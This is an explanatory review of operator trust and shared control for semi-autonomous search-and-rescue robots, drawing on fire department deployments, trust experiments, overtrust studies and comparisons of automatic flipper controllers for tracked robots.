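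Dog handlers build trust in their dogs through double-blind exercises, in which neither the handler nor the tester knows where the hidden person is. Nobody can give the answer away, so the handler has to rely on the dog. Handlers also learn when to doubt the dog, such as on hot, dry days, when scent rises and is harder to follow than on cool nights. Robot operators could likewise learn which conditions make an automatic function unreliable, so that they don't have to rely only on a general feeling about autonomy.

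The comparison is limited because three handlers are a very small sample, and all of them had chosen to spend years training with dogs. A dog also does something its handler can't, since, as David pointed out, handlers who knew where the missing person was would not need the dog. A robot's operator, by contrast, can usually steer the robot and so can take over from it. Operators may therefore accept automation of work they could never do themselves, such as building a three-dimensional map from laser readings, more readily than automation of the driving.

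### New York and Los Angeles in 2026

New York's fire department, the FDNY, has two four-legged Spot robots made by Boston Dynamics. One carries cameras and a sensor, and the other has an arm, according to Fire Apparatus Magazine's *Fire Departments Adopt Robotic Technologies for Their Operations*. As the department prepared to put them into service, Vision Systems Design's *FDNY to Place Two Boston Dynamics "Spot" Robots in Service* (2022) reported that firefighters would control both remotely, although Spot can operate autonomously.

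The department's own account four years later is consistent with this. *FDNY Explores Convergence of Robotics for Public Safety Operations* (McNabb, 2026) reports a conference talk by Mike Leo, a captain in the department's robotics unit. He described a team in which an operator controls the drone or robot while an assistant helps and looks after safety. A data specialist manages the incoming data, and an officer interprets it for the incident commander. In effect, the department has divided the work among several people instead of having the robot do more of it.

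WABC's local television report *How FDNY is using robots in firefighting* (2026) describes the equipment's autonomy in stronger terms than the department does. It says the equipment, from drones to robot dogs, has "remarkable autonomous capabilities" but doesn't name any. Spot's software handles balance and footsteps even under remote control, but operators have little reason to object to that.

They have also had few chances to use the robots in real emergencies. In February 2026 WABC counted only one, the deadly collapse of a parking garage in 2023. The department's chief of operations said at the time that the robot sent back video from inside and the crew then flew drones in, according to a news report that Boston Dynamics reproduces on its website. In March Leo described another, in which a robot dog approached a leaking steam main near Grand Central Station and helped responders find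 the exact source. Even two calls in four years would give operators almost no real experience of what they could safely delegate.

Firefighters at the Los Angeles City Fire Department drive the Thermite RS3, a tracked vehicle with a water cannon, by remote control. The maker advertised the sale as the country's first of a robotic firefighting vehicle, in a press release reposted on a firefighters' forum as *LA City FD Robot*. According to Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026), the department sees the greatest value in keeping crews out of places they might not survive while still putting out the fire. Remote control already provides that benefit, so the department doesn't need a self-driving robot for it.

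Official announcements can blur the difference between a remote-controlled robot and an autonomous one. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security described a test in El Paso of Cerberus, a robot built on Spot with cameras, an arm and communications equipment. The announcement, published by Newsroom America as *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026), links such tests to "increasingly capable autonomous systems". But the use it describes is remote control, with responders able to move Cerberus into an area, look around and collect information from a safe distance.

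New York's priorities also lie mostly outside driving. Leo said that many robotic systems are still new and can be difficult to operate in demanding environments. McNabb's list of improvements from the talk includes better integration of data and sensors, AI tools to help analyse the data, stronger communications, and open platforms that let different technologies work together, but it does not include robots that drive themselves.

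## How operators decide whether to let the robot drive

An operator whose robot can drive itself must decide repeatedly during a mission whether to let it. The best-known account of this choice comes from John Lee and Neville Moray's 1994 study of people running industrial plants. They argued that people hand a task to automation when they trust it more than their own ability to do the task by hand, and otherwise keep control. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

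### Trust against self-confidence

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments using a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill germs. Operators could run the plant's three controllers automatically or by hand, and had to deal with faults. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

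In one study reviewed by Lewis and colleagues, operators' trust reacted slowly, and even a brief fault affected it over several trials. When faults continued, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then gradually recovered even though the faults went on, probably because the operators had learned what to expect. Other studies in the review found that faults people know about in advance do not necessarily reduce their trust.

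The second experiment linked the ratings to what operators did. In simplified form, the rule is

**use the automation if trust − self-confidence > personal bias**

Suppose a driver with no bias rates their trust in the robot at 6 out of 10 and their self-confidence at 8. Trust minus self-confidence is −2, so the driver steers by hand. After two near misses on loose brick, the driver's self-confidence drops to 5. The difference is now +1, so the driver hands control to the robot. A colleague with the same ratings but a bias of 2 towards manual driving would keep steering.

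Lee tracked operators' trust in the automation and their self-confidence from trial to trial. These two measures and each operator's bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. A third experiment repeated the result with different faults and found that the biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation. In a fourth, operators checked the automation more often when they did not trust it. An operator who distrusts the robot but lets it drive may therefore save little attention.

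One study in Lewis and colleagues' review found that only the difference between people's trust in automation and their self-confidence predicted whether they relied on it. Later work with a higher level of automation did not reproduce this pattern. In the later work, trust depended on how the system behaved, such as whether it gave false diagnoses, and self-confidence depended on the operators' traits and history, including whether they had been responsible for accidents.

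### Keeping control at any price

Operators were also much readier to take control back than to give it up. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, report that before severe accidents in the simulated plant, operators switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible. When a disturbance made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, and the rest kept working by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

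The rule could explain this if the operators were overconfident or had a strong bias towards manual control. The remedy would differ between the two cases. Seeing a recording of the collisions might change an overconfident operator's behaviour, but an operator who wants to be in control could accept that the robot drives better and still refuse to hand over.

How much control operators want may also depend on how hard the task is. *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa in which people guided a robot arm towards objects. For awkwardly placed objects, most people preferred a mode in which the arm moved to the target on its own, and they liked its precision. Opinions were split for easy objects, because people felt more in control without this mode. After seeing the robot make a mistake, they also distrusted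 the mode in which they couldn't intervene. A stop button or an easy way to take over might therefore make operators more willing to let a robot drive.

Reluctance can also sustain itself, because an operator who always drives by hand never sees how well the robot would have driven and so has no reason to trust it more. According to Lewis and colleagues, people whose trust has fallen take longer to return to automation when the risk is high, as it usually is in a rescue. The firefighters who took back control five metres into the NIFTi tunnel had little time to watch the robot recover. Ordering crews to use a function may not help, because operators may "creatively disable" automation they do not trust, even when company policy or regulations require it.

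### Robots that fail partway through a run

A robot constantly meets new ground and its reliability can change within minutes, whereas a plant operator's process behaves in much the same way every day. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, tested how such changes affect trust in remote driving. Participants had to steer a robot through a slalom course as fast as possible without hitting anything, passing each gate on the correct side, while doing other tasks.

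Participants could let the robot drive itself or drive it themselves with some protection against collisions, which is close to safeguarded teleoperation. Labels on boxes along the course gave directions such as "turn right", which the operator could read through the camera. The researchers had given the robot a fixed programme with wrong turns at certain points, although it appeared to read the same directions from printed codes. Each participant completed several runs, with the unreliable stretch at different points, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not distort the comparison.

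The failures reduced trust and changed how often and when participants switched modes, as well as how they rated their own performance. In Lewis and colleagues' account of these experiments, trust ratings after the run fell most when the failures came in the middle or last part.

Much of that difference came from asking about trust only at the end of the run. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), participants pressed a button at intervals during the run to show whether their trust had gone up or down. Early failures lowered trust, but the drop did not show up in the final questionnaire. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's behaviour.

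A crew testing a new function should ask the operator about trust during the exercise as well as afterwards, because a final rating can depend on when the robot made its mistakes. Suppose a robot takes two wrong turns in the first two minutes of a ten-minute run and then drives perfectly. The operator may watch it nervously until minute six, relax, and rate their trust at 8 out of 10 at the end. If the same mistakes came in the last two minutes, the rating might be 4. That rating of 8 would not reflect the four minutes after the mistakes when the operator was too worried to search for victims.

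Two further results don't fit the rule well: participants changed how they divided the driving when the robot displayed how confident it was, and this effect did not depend on their trust in the robot. An operator may take over for one difficult turn because the display shows low confidence, without trusting the robot less overall, so counting takeovers is a poor way to measure trust.

In the 2012 experiment, participants' trust also depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. If operators trust the robot less after driving badly themselves, trust and self-confidence are not independent, and researchers cannot simply subtract one from the other. In the studies of plant automation, by contrast, self-confidence did not fall when the automation became less reliable. However, thinking a run went well is not quite the same as being confident in one's skill.

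Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, found that when a robot fails repeatedly, how people see it depends on the type and order of the failures and on whether the robot shows that it has detected them. Designers may therefore need to respond differently to a robot that stops in the same doorway every time than to one that fails unpredictably.

### What explanations did for searchers

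For the thesis *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue*, Katharina Gabrecht first joined British rescue teams to learn about their working methods and attitudes to robots. Gabrecht then ran three experiments in which people searched for targets with a semi-autonomous robot. The experiments varied how much the robot explained, how reliable it was, how easily people could follow what it was doing, and how complex the task was.

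Participants found fuller messages clearer than short ones, and thought a robot that gave explanations was more competent and efficient and malfunctioned less. Greater transparency also made the robot seem more trustworthy, though Gabrecht wanted that result investigated further. Neither explanations nor greater transparency improved the team's performance or reduced the workload. The robot's reliability had the strongest influence on trust, workload and performance.

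Only a robot with an average reliability of 97% significantly improved the team's performance and shortened the mission compared with driving entirely by hand. According to the thesis, no robot was that reliable in 2016. The figure applies to one search task and is not a general threshold, but it suggests why a crew might sensibly reject a robot that works nine times out of ten. Someone has to notice and correct each failure, which takes time and attention.

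In complex tasks, participants let the robot find more of the targets and missed more of its errors, whereas in simple tasks they found more targets by hand. Gabrecht therefore recorded both the robot's programmed reliability and the performance each participant saw, since someone who overlooks half the mistakes may rate a poor robot as highly as a good one.

A research project involving Holly Yanco's laboratory, reported on the grants website Grantome, found that people trusted a robot more when they had less situation awareness. Information about the robot's status could also increase trust, but it added to their workload. A designer who measured only trust could therefore count a poor camera view as an improvement.

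### When operator and robot disagree about the ground

Many decisions to take over concern terrain, which the operator and the software may judge differently. Feng and colleagues attribute these disagreements partly to the difference between a person's judgement and a calculated score, and partly to the delay in the communication link.

The robot's sensors check its surroundings continuously, whereas the operator concentrates on whatever stands out and may look at a hazard without recognising it. When their workload is heavy, people rely more on the most obvious cues and check the robot's output less. When the two disagree, either can be right. An experienced operator may know that an obstacle the robot has marked is only a curtain, while the robot may detect from vibration that its tracks are starting to slip, which the video doesn't show.

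Operators can also trust some of the robot's functions more than others. An operator might trust the robot's map but not its choice of route, or accept its route but not its speed. A single question about trust in "the robot" would not measure these differences.

Feng and colleagues propose several measures of how well the two judgements fit together. One of them, operator-side acceptability, is the share of the robot's risk estimates that fall within the range the operator accepts:

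**acceptability = number of estimates within the operator's range ÷ total number of estimates**

Suppose the robot divides a corridor into five stretches and estimates their risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5. An operator who accepts risks up to 0.3 would accept the first three stretches, so acceptability is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. With the same terrain and software, a more cautious operator with a limit of 0.15 would accept only the first stretch, for a score of 0.2, and a bolder one with a limit of 0.45 would accept four, for a score of 0.8.

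Another proposed measure compares the points at which the operator and the robot would refuse to go on. If the robot is set to cross anything up to 0.5 and the first operator stops at 0.3, their limits are 0.2 apart. On a scale with a range of 1, their alignment is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Conflict will start in the gap between the two limits, because the robot would drive over the last two stretches and the operator would try to stop it.

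Feng and colleagues present these measures as preliminary. An operator's limit is hard to pin down, since people may accept a risk they would refuse in a drill when a victim is calling for help. Acceptability also depends entirely on the robot's own estimates. If a software fault halved every estimate in the corridor, to 0.05, 0.1, 0.125, 0.2 and 0.25, all five would fall below the operator's limit of 0.3. Acceptability would rise from 0.6 to the maximum of 1.0, although the floor would be as dangerous as before.

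### Following a robot that has already failed

People may also accept a robot they know is bad. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot to safety. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, and did not tell them what the experiment was about. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each person to a meeting room. For some of them, it first entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

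While the volunteer was reading a magazine article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot, now lit up, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, though half had watched it guide them badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up studies, the researchers told some people that the robot had broken down, or had it point to a dark room with no visible exit. Even when it pointed to the dark room, most people did not leave by the safe route they had used to enter.

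Participants' opinions of the robot did not predict whether they followed it. Some rated it a poor guide and followed it anyway, according to Lewis and colleagues. In an earlier computer simulation by the same researchers, people distrusted an unreliable robot and were less willing to follow it. Researchers at Georgia Tech suspect that participants came to see the robot as an authority figure under the time pressure of a realistic emergency.

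The experiment is limited as evidence about rescue crews because its participants were trying to get out of a building and had no controls, no training and no responsibility for the robot. Following a sign to another exit could be reasonable when the corridor is full of smoke, and students in a university experiment may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm.

People who are steering can also defer to the robot. Mason and colleagues had 12 people drive a small robot through a maze taped on the floor while walking beside it. At each junction, a screen on the robot recommended a direction that a researcher secretly chose. Participants could have solved the maze by looking ahead, but they ignored only 38 of 514 recommendations, about 7%. That figure probably understates their independence, because the advice adapted to the new position each time someone left the route. But in the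 group that got good directions on the first run and bad ones on the second, all but one participant followed the robot into a dead end.

Trust recovered when the advice became good again, though nobody gave the robot another 10 out of 10. The dip in trust was not statistically significant with so few participants.

Experts can also over-trust automation. Lewis and colleagues review cases in which skilled specialists trusted faulty diagnostic software and pilots reported failing to monitor the autopilot because they trusted it too much. People tend to over-rely on automation when their workload is high, so a rescue operator who refuses help in an easy corridor might accept it too readily on a difficult staircase while handling radio calls.

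Explanations can make this worse. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which a robot directed people away from where the crowd was going. People were more likely to follow the robot when it gave an explanation. An explanation would help an operator judge the robot's advice if it revealed what the robot had overlooked, but one that merely sounds convincing could lead the operator to repeat the robot's mistake.

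### Acceptance and justified reliance

Acceptance is how much of the driving the operator lets the robot do. Relying on the robot is justified when it can handle the stretch it has been given. A trial has to measure both acceptance and whether the reliance is justified, as an invented example shows. Two operators each cross 20 stretches of rubble with the same robot, which can safely manage 14 of them by itself.

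| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot drove, and could manage | 12 | 8 |
| Robot drove, but could not manage | 0 | 4 |
| Operator drove, though the robot could manage | 2 | 6 |
| Operator drove, and the robot could not manage | 6 | 2 |
| **Share of stretches handed over** | **60%** | **60%** |

Operators A and B let the robot drive equally often, but A hands over nearly all the stretches it can drive safely and none of the others. B hands over four stretches that put the robot in danger and manually drives six that it could have handled. A campaign to build trust might raise B's acceptance rate to 80% and cause more accidents. B needs to learn where the robot fails instead.

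To learn what the robot could have managed on each stretch, the trainer needs to run it over the course without help, preferably many times. People tend to judge too soon. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), participants monitoring a simulated robot arm in virtual reality judged its reliability before they had enough evidence. If a robot succeeds on 90% of stretches and its failures are independent, it has about a 35% chance of completing ten in a row without a mistake. Ten flawless stretches in training would therefore not show that the robot had reached the 97% reliability at which Gabrecht's participants began to do better than they did by hand.

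## Automating one part of the driving: the flippers

Operators may trust one of a robot's functions and not another, so a designer can start by automating a function that operators are willing to give up. On a tracked robot, the flippers are a good candidate. In 2014, Zimmermann, Zuzánek, Reinstein and Hlaváč proposed a controller that sets the flippers while the operator still decides where the robot goes, how fast it moves and when it stops. Pecka, Zimmermann and colleagues later extended it.

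Automatic flipper control is harder in one way when a person steers, because the software can't predict where the robot will go next. It has to keep reacting to the ground beneath and just ahead of the robot, whereas a robot that chooses its own route can plan how to place its flippers on each step of a staircase.

### How the software picks a flipper position

Zimmermann's group at the Czech Technical University in Prague has worked on automatic flipper control for more than a decade. Sedláček's early student project there, *Autonomous flipper control for a tracked robot using 2D vertical laser scan*, measured the terrain's profile with a scanner on the front of the robot and adjusted the flippers to match. The operator could switch the system on for just part of a drive, such as a staircase. *Adaptive traversability*, also from the university, outlines later controllers that combine a height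 map of the terrain with the robot's state, including its tilt, and learn from recorded drives.

The controller in *Controlling Robot Morphology from Incomplete Measurements*, for example, picks one of five preset flipper poses. The robot's laser scanner takes three seconds to sweep the surroundings. The software then divides a strip 50 centimetres wide and 2 metres long into 100 square tiles and calculates the average height of each. It chooses a pose from these heights and the robot's sideways and forward tilt, speed, flipper angles and motor current. Four symmetrical poses were enough for most terrain, and one of them has both a soft and a stiff version, which brings the total to five.

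To train the controller, the researchers drove the robot by hand over pallets and a staircase and marked which poses were safe in which situations. A pose gained points if a person had marked it as safe and lost points for steep tilt or rough motion. The software learned from these records to predict how many points each pose would earn over the rest of the crossing, and how uncertain that prediction was.

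The uncertainty matters because water and smoke leave gaps in the height map. The software considers only poses whose probability of a non-negative total exceeds a set limit, and picks the one with the highest expected total. Suppose the limit is 80%. If pose A has an expected total of 3 points but only a 70% chance of a non-negative total, and pose B has an expected total of 2 points and a 90% chance, the robot uses pose B.

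If no pose passes, the robot stops and probes the hidden ground with its arm. If that doesn't help, it prompts the operator to set the flippers by hand. The operator then has to take over where the ground is hardest for the software to assess, perhaps after several minutes of not thinking about the flippers.

Three operators tried this controller, without the arm, in a forest, on stairs and in a hallway, covering 775 metres in total. They saw only what the robot's sensors showed. In the manual runs, they switched between flipper poses themselves. On the stairs, automatic flippers cut the two inexperienced operators' median times from 267 to 158 seconds and from 274 to 179. The experienced operator's time fell only from 154 to 151 seconds, and he or she was slower with automatic flippers on one forest obstacle.

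Changing the pose by hand took about a second each time, with the robot standing still. The first novice changed pose only 12 times on the stairs, so these stops account for only about 12 of the 109 seconds saved. The novice probably spent much of the rest working out which pose to use. That would fit the operators' reports that their load was much lower with automatic flippers. But Pecka, Zimmermann and colleagues give no load scores, and three operators are too few to show how much a typical crew would gain.

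### Six ways to work the flippers

The 2025 comparison by Číhala and colleagues is the group's most direct attempt to measure both the operator's load and the driving. They criticise researchers for assuming that automatic flippers reduce the load, including their own group in a 2014 paper.

An experienced operator drove a simulated robot over 13 obstacles, including pallets, ramps and a staircase that went up and down. The operator watched the robot from outside and always controlled speed and heading by hand. The robot drove on its four large flippers and had no main tracks, so it could easily get stuck if its underside touched the ground.

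The six methods differed only in how the flippers moved. In continuous manual control, the operator drove with the left stick of a game controller and tilted the flippers with the right stick, using four shoulder buttons to select which flippers moved. In a simpler manual method, the operator chose among five preset poses. A third method used the same presets, but if the robot didn't move when commanded to drive forward, the software overrode the operator's choice and pushed all four flippers down to lift the body free.

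Two methods controlled the flippers autonomously. In one, a neural network chose among the presets, again with automatic unsticking. In the other, a network set the angle of each flipper directly.

The sixth method was new and semi-autonomous. It has two parts, and the operator switches the front flippers between them. The first keeps the robot's belly off the ground by turning each flipper at a speed that depends on the gap underneath:

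**flipper speed = p × (desired clearance − actual clearance)**

Here p is a constant that sets how strongly the flippers react. If the desired clearance is 7 centimetres, the actual clearance is 4, and p is 10 degrees per second for each centimetre, the flipper pushes down at 30 degrees per second and slows as the body rises. The second part prepares the robot to climb by lining the front flippers up with the steepest slope just ahead in the height map, so that the robot meets the obstacle smoothly. The map is coarse so that small bumps don't set the flippers moving. The rear flippers always use the first part.

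### What the comparison found

To measure the load, Číhala and colleagues added up the time for which each button or stick axis was in use:

**load = total time in use, summed over all buttons and axes**

If an operator pushes the driving stick for 10 seconds and also holds one shoulder button and the flipper stick for 4 of those seconds, the load is 10 + 4 + 4 = 18. With automatic flippers, the load for the same crossing would be 10. The researchers then converted each load to a score between 0 and 1.

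The quality score is the average of a shock score and a ground clearance score. The shock score falls as the robot's acceleration rises. The clearance score is 0 if the belly touches the ground and 1 if the gap is as large as on flat ground. The researchers divided each crossing into ten stretches and took the largest value from each, so that one mistake at the start would not ruin the score of an otherwise good crossing. A method that failed to cross an obstacle got the worst possible scores for it, a load of 1 and a quality of 0.

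| Method | Load (lower is better) | Quality (higher is better) | Shock score | Clearance score | Obstacles crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous manual | 0.553 | 0.774 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 13 |
| Manual presets | 0.644 | 0.373 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 7 |
| Manual presets with unsticking | 0.356 | 0.723 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 13 |
| Semi-autonomous | 0.400 | 0.738 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 13 |
| Autonomous presets with unsticking | 0.357 | 0.704 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 13 |
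| Continuous autonomous | 0.683 | 0.322 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 6 |

The semi-autonomous method had a load score 28% lower than continuous manual control, and its quality was about 5% lower. That looks like a good trade-off for an operator who also has to look for victims. But manual presets with unsticking gave very similar results, with slightly lower quality and a slightly lower load. Results from one operator aren't enough to tell which of the two is better.

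Manual control leads in quality only because of its ground clearance. Its rides were the roughest of the four methods that crossed every obstacle. Číhala and colleagues explain that the robot's body always hid at least one flipper, even when viewed from outside, so the operator struggled to keep all four on the ground. If shock made up more than about 70% of the quality score, and ground clearance the rest, the semi-autonomous method would score higher. A crew carrying a delicate sensor might well prefer its smoother ride.

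The outside view also makes the result less applicable to real missions, because steering four flippers through the robot's own cameras would be much harder. The three operators in the 2016 tests worked from sensor data alone, which may be one reason automation helped the novices there so much.

Automatic unsticking made a larger difference than the choice between manual and autonomous presets. The operator using presets failed on six obstacles without it and on none with it. The remedy is crude because it starts only once the robot is stuck, usually with its belly on the ground. On three of the obstacles, the normal flipper control sometimes put the robot straight back on the obstacle when it took over again.

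### Does poor automation increase the load?

Číhala and colleagues conclude that unreliable automatic flippers increase the operator's load, because the operator has to compensate with speed and steering. In the table, continuous autonomous control has a higher load than continuous manual control (0.683 against 0.553). But the autonomous control failed on 7 of the 13 obstacles, and each failure counts as a load of 1 regardless of how much the operator did.

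The published results include scores for each obstacle, so the next table compares the methods excluding the failures, on only the six obstacles that continuous autonomous control crossed.

| Method | Load on all 13 obstacles | Load on the six | Quality on the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous manual | 0.553 | 0.528 | 0.793 |
| Semi-autonomous | 0.400 | 0.372 | 0.765 |
| Autonomous presets with unsticking | 0.357 | 0.342 | 0.737 |
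| Manual presets with unsticking | 0.356 | 0.340 | 0.720 |
| Continuous autonomous | 0.683 | 0.313 | 0.698 |

Continuous autonomous control had the highest load of the five methods overall, but the lowest on these six obstacles. Its poor overall score therefore comes from the penalty for failures, not from the operator's recorded actions.

The researchers could still be right. The six obstacles are the ones where the automation worked, and there are no load measurements for the other seven, where operators would have to compensate most. For the method's average load to match manual control's, its failed attempts would need to average about 0.76, which equals manual control's highest score on any single obstacle. That is possible but would take a great deal of compensating. The researchers also say they saw this extra effort in the field, though their experiment doesn't confirm it.

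A penalty for failure is still reasonable when a crew has to choose a method, since a stuck robot may block the only way in. But reporting the number of failures separately from the load on the operator would be clearer. A crew could then see that this method demands little of the operator until it fails, and that it failed on more than half of the obstacles.

The method also needs a fairer test. Číhala and colleagues trained all their networks to imitate a human driver so that the comparison would be even, but the design they copied had learned by trial and error and might have coped better in its original form.

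### What button time leaves out

The formula printed for the load score has a problem of its own. It compares the button time x with a reference value r, which is the smallest load the obstacle requires:

**score = 2 − 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−x/r))**

This formula gives a score of 1 when there is no button time, about 0.54 when the button time equals the reference, and close to 0 when the button time is very long. The score therefore falls as the load rises. The results use the opposite direction, with low scores being good and failures getting a 1. That direction is almost certainly the intended one, because working four flippers by hand must take more button time than leaving them to software.

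Subtracting the formula from 1 would correct its direction. But if the reference really were the minimum, no score could then be below about 0.46, and most of the reported scores are lower. The scores can still rank the methods, but they can't be converted back into seconds, so a load score 28% lower does not mean 28% less time on the buttons.

Button time is easy to record, doesn't interrupt the operator and gives a separate result for every obstacle. Heart rate changes too slowly to do the last of these, as Číhala and colleagues point out. They also cite earlier research that found a strong link between the number of commands and the load. But their formula adds up how long the operator uses each control, not how many commands the operator gives. It therefore assigns a higher load to someone who calmly holds the stick forward for ten seconds than to someone who makes five quick, anxious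 corrections.

The controller's layout also affects the result. To move one flipper, the operator has to hold a shoulder button and push a stick, and both actions count toward the measured load. A controller with a separate lever for each flipper would halve the load measured for that movement, but the operator would have to think just as hard.

Presets have the opposite effect, because a short press selects one, however long the operator spent choosing it. This may explain why manual and autonomous presets, both with unsticking, had almost the same load (0.356 and 0.357). The network probably still saved the operator some thinking by choosing the pose, but button time doesn't measure that. The researchers found that even an experienced operator could not cope with more than the existing presets, a limit on memory and judgement that would hardly affect the time spent pressing buttons.

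Most importantly, button time doesn't measure the effort of watching and worrying. An operator who doesn't trust the automatic flippers may watch them throughout the crossing, ready to stop the robot, yet record little button time. A questionnaire such as NASA-TLX or a second task could detect this mental load, but the comparison used neither.

### Flippers without a map

Most automatic flipper controllers, including the semi-autonomous method from 2025, rely on a height map. The map is least reliable directly beneath the robot, where it matters most, because the robot's body blocks the sensors' view. The software therefore uses earlier readings of that ground and estimates how far the robot has moved since. When the tracks slip, the estimate is wrong, and the controller sets the flippers for terrain that isn't under the robot.

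Číhala, Sarga and colleagues (2026) tested a controller that works without a map in *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots*. It follows two simple rules: keep the body level, and push down with the flippers if the robot stops moving. If the nose tips up, for example, the rear flippers push down and the front ones lift until the robot is level again.

The second rule makes the earlier unsticking more precise. The software treats the robot as stuck if its commanded speed is above 0.1 metres per second but its measured position has varied by less than 2 millimetres over the last half second. It then drives all four flippers down. If the robot is still stuck after 8 seconds, the software raises the flippers for 2.5 seconds before trying again, so that the robot doesn't stay stranded on fully lowered flippers.

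When the two rules conflict, levelling has priority. Suppose levelling would raise a flipper at 0.4 radians per second while unsticking would lower it. The software lets unsticking cancel at most half of the levelling command, so the flipper still rises at at least 0.2 radians per second. Unsticking can therefore slow the levelling but can't make the robot tip further.

Unsticking takes a decision away from the operator for a few seconds. Lifting the body could be a bad idea under a low beam or on rubble that might shift. Under the 2026 rule, an operator could end the lift by letting go of the driving stick, since the robot counts as stuck only while it has a command to move. But the flippers would then retract, and the robot might settle back onto whatever had caught it.

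The researchers compared the new controller with 12 others and with two kinds of manual driving. They ran each method ten times on a simulated course with 12 obstacles and ten times over a pallet with a real robot. The quality score now included tilt as well as shock and clearance, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025.

In simulation, an expert driving by hand and watching from outside still scored highest, at 0.888. The new controller came closest, at 0.817, when all the controllers had to rely on the robot's own sensors. On the real pallet, manual driving scored 0.810, whether the expert moved each flipper separately or chose presets. The best automatic method scored 0.721 and the new controller 0.703. The new controller's main weakness was ground clearance, because without a map it cannot raise the body until the obstacle is underneath.

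The new controller did better where sensor errors made the map wrong. In one demonstration, the researchers hid a log in tall grass, which laser beams can't penetrate. The controller that had done best on the real pallet treated the gap the log made in the grass as a drop. It lowered the front flippers, which slid under the log and trapped the robot. The new controller drove over the log without trouble. A rescue robot could have the same problem with insulation or loose cloth over rubble, although one demonstration with a log is weak evidence for that.

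The 2026 results also suggest that simulation overstates how well map-based control works. The peak error in the robot's map was five times higher on the real pallet than in simulation. The two-part controller from 2025, now tested with nobody driving, scored 0.801 in simulation and 0.657 on the pallet. Its clearance score on the pallet was 0.528 with an accurate map and 0.323 with the robot's own map. A real operator might therefore have to correct the controller more often than the 2025 load score of 0.400 suggests.

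Newer work has focused more on improving automatic flipper control than on measuring how it helps operators. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flipper Control of Tracked Robots* (2023) gives the burden on operators as a reason for automating, but designs its controller for fast and smooth crossings. Číhala, Sarga and colleagues did not measure operator load. They had software steer the robot in every automatic run so that no operator could influence the comparison, which left those runs without an operator whose load they could measure.

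The simulation results give a rough indication of the operator's workload. The automatic unsticking rule had to work the flippers for 7% to 15% of the distance across the obstacles with most of the other controllers, but for at most 0.2% with the two-part controller from 2025. Without that rule, an operator would have had to step in each time the robot got stuck, so a controller that rarely gets stuck could spare the operator a good deal of work even if its ride is no smoother.

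## Sharing the steering between operator and robot

Automatic flippers leave the steering to the operator. Software that also steers the robot can work against the operator, especially if it misjudges what the operator is trying to do. Designers have mostly used three methods for sharing the steering: the robot limits the operator's commands, mixes them with its own, or follows a planned path that the operator can shift.

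### Limiting the command

Safeguarded driving needs the least guesswork, because the software only has to know how far away the obstacles are. The robots in Bruemmer, Few and colleagues' *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (2005), from the Idaho National Laboratory, kept calculating the highest speed from which they could still stop about 5 centimetres short of an obstacle. For a robot that brakes at a constant rate, that speed is

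**top speed = √(2 × braking rate × (distance to obstacle − safety margin))**

Suppose the robot brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and keeps a margin of 5 centimetres. At 30 centimetres from a wall it can drive at up to √(2 × 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.5 metres per second, and at 10 centimetres only up to 0.22. It stops at the same point however hard the operator pushes the joystick, which makes its behaviour easy to predict. When it drives past an obstacle, it may slow down but doesn't stop.

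The Idaho joystick resisted movement in a blocked direction and vibrated if the operator kept pushing. Operators could still be puzzled when the robot stopped in a doorway, because the door frame disappears from the camera's view long before the robot is through, so they see the next room but not what is blocking the robot.

### Safe and shared modes in the Idaho experiments

The Idaho robots had four modes: fully manual, safe (driving with the safeguard), shared and autonomous. In shared mode the robot found its own way around nearby obstacles and gave way temporarily when the operator moved the joystick. In autonomous mode the operator only assigned tasks, such as searching a region. The experiments tested the safe and shared modes but not the autonomous one.

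In the first experiment, 107 visitors to a science exposition each had 60 seconds to find five objects, including two mannequins and a mock explosive device. They had no practice beforehand, and their average age was 14. Those in shared mode found 2.87 objects on average, compared with 2.35 in safe mode.

The third experiment used a larger maze and 120 volunteers, mostly school students, in teams of six. Two people drove, two worked the camera and two navigated with a map that showed where three mannequins were. Teams in shared mode got all three mannequins in view in 467 seconds on average, against 641 in safe mode. They also moved the joystick less and made it vibrate 16.8 times per run instead of 25.1. Bruemmer and colleagues count each vibration as a navigational error. Dividing the averages gives about 2.2 errors a minute in shared mode and 2.3 in safe mode, so errors fell roughly in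 proportion to run time.

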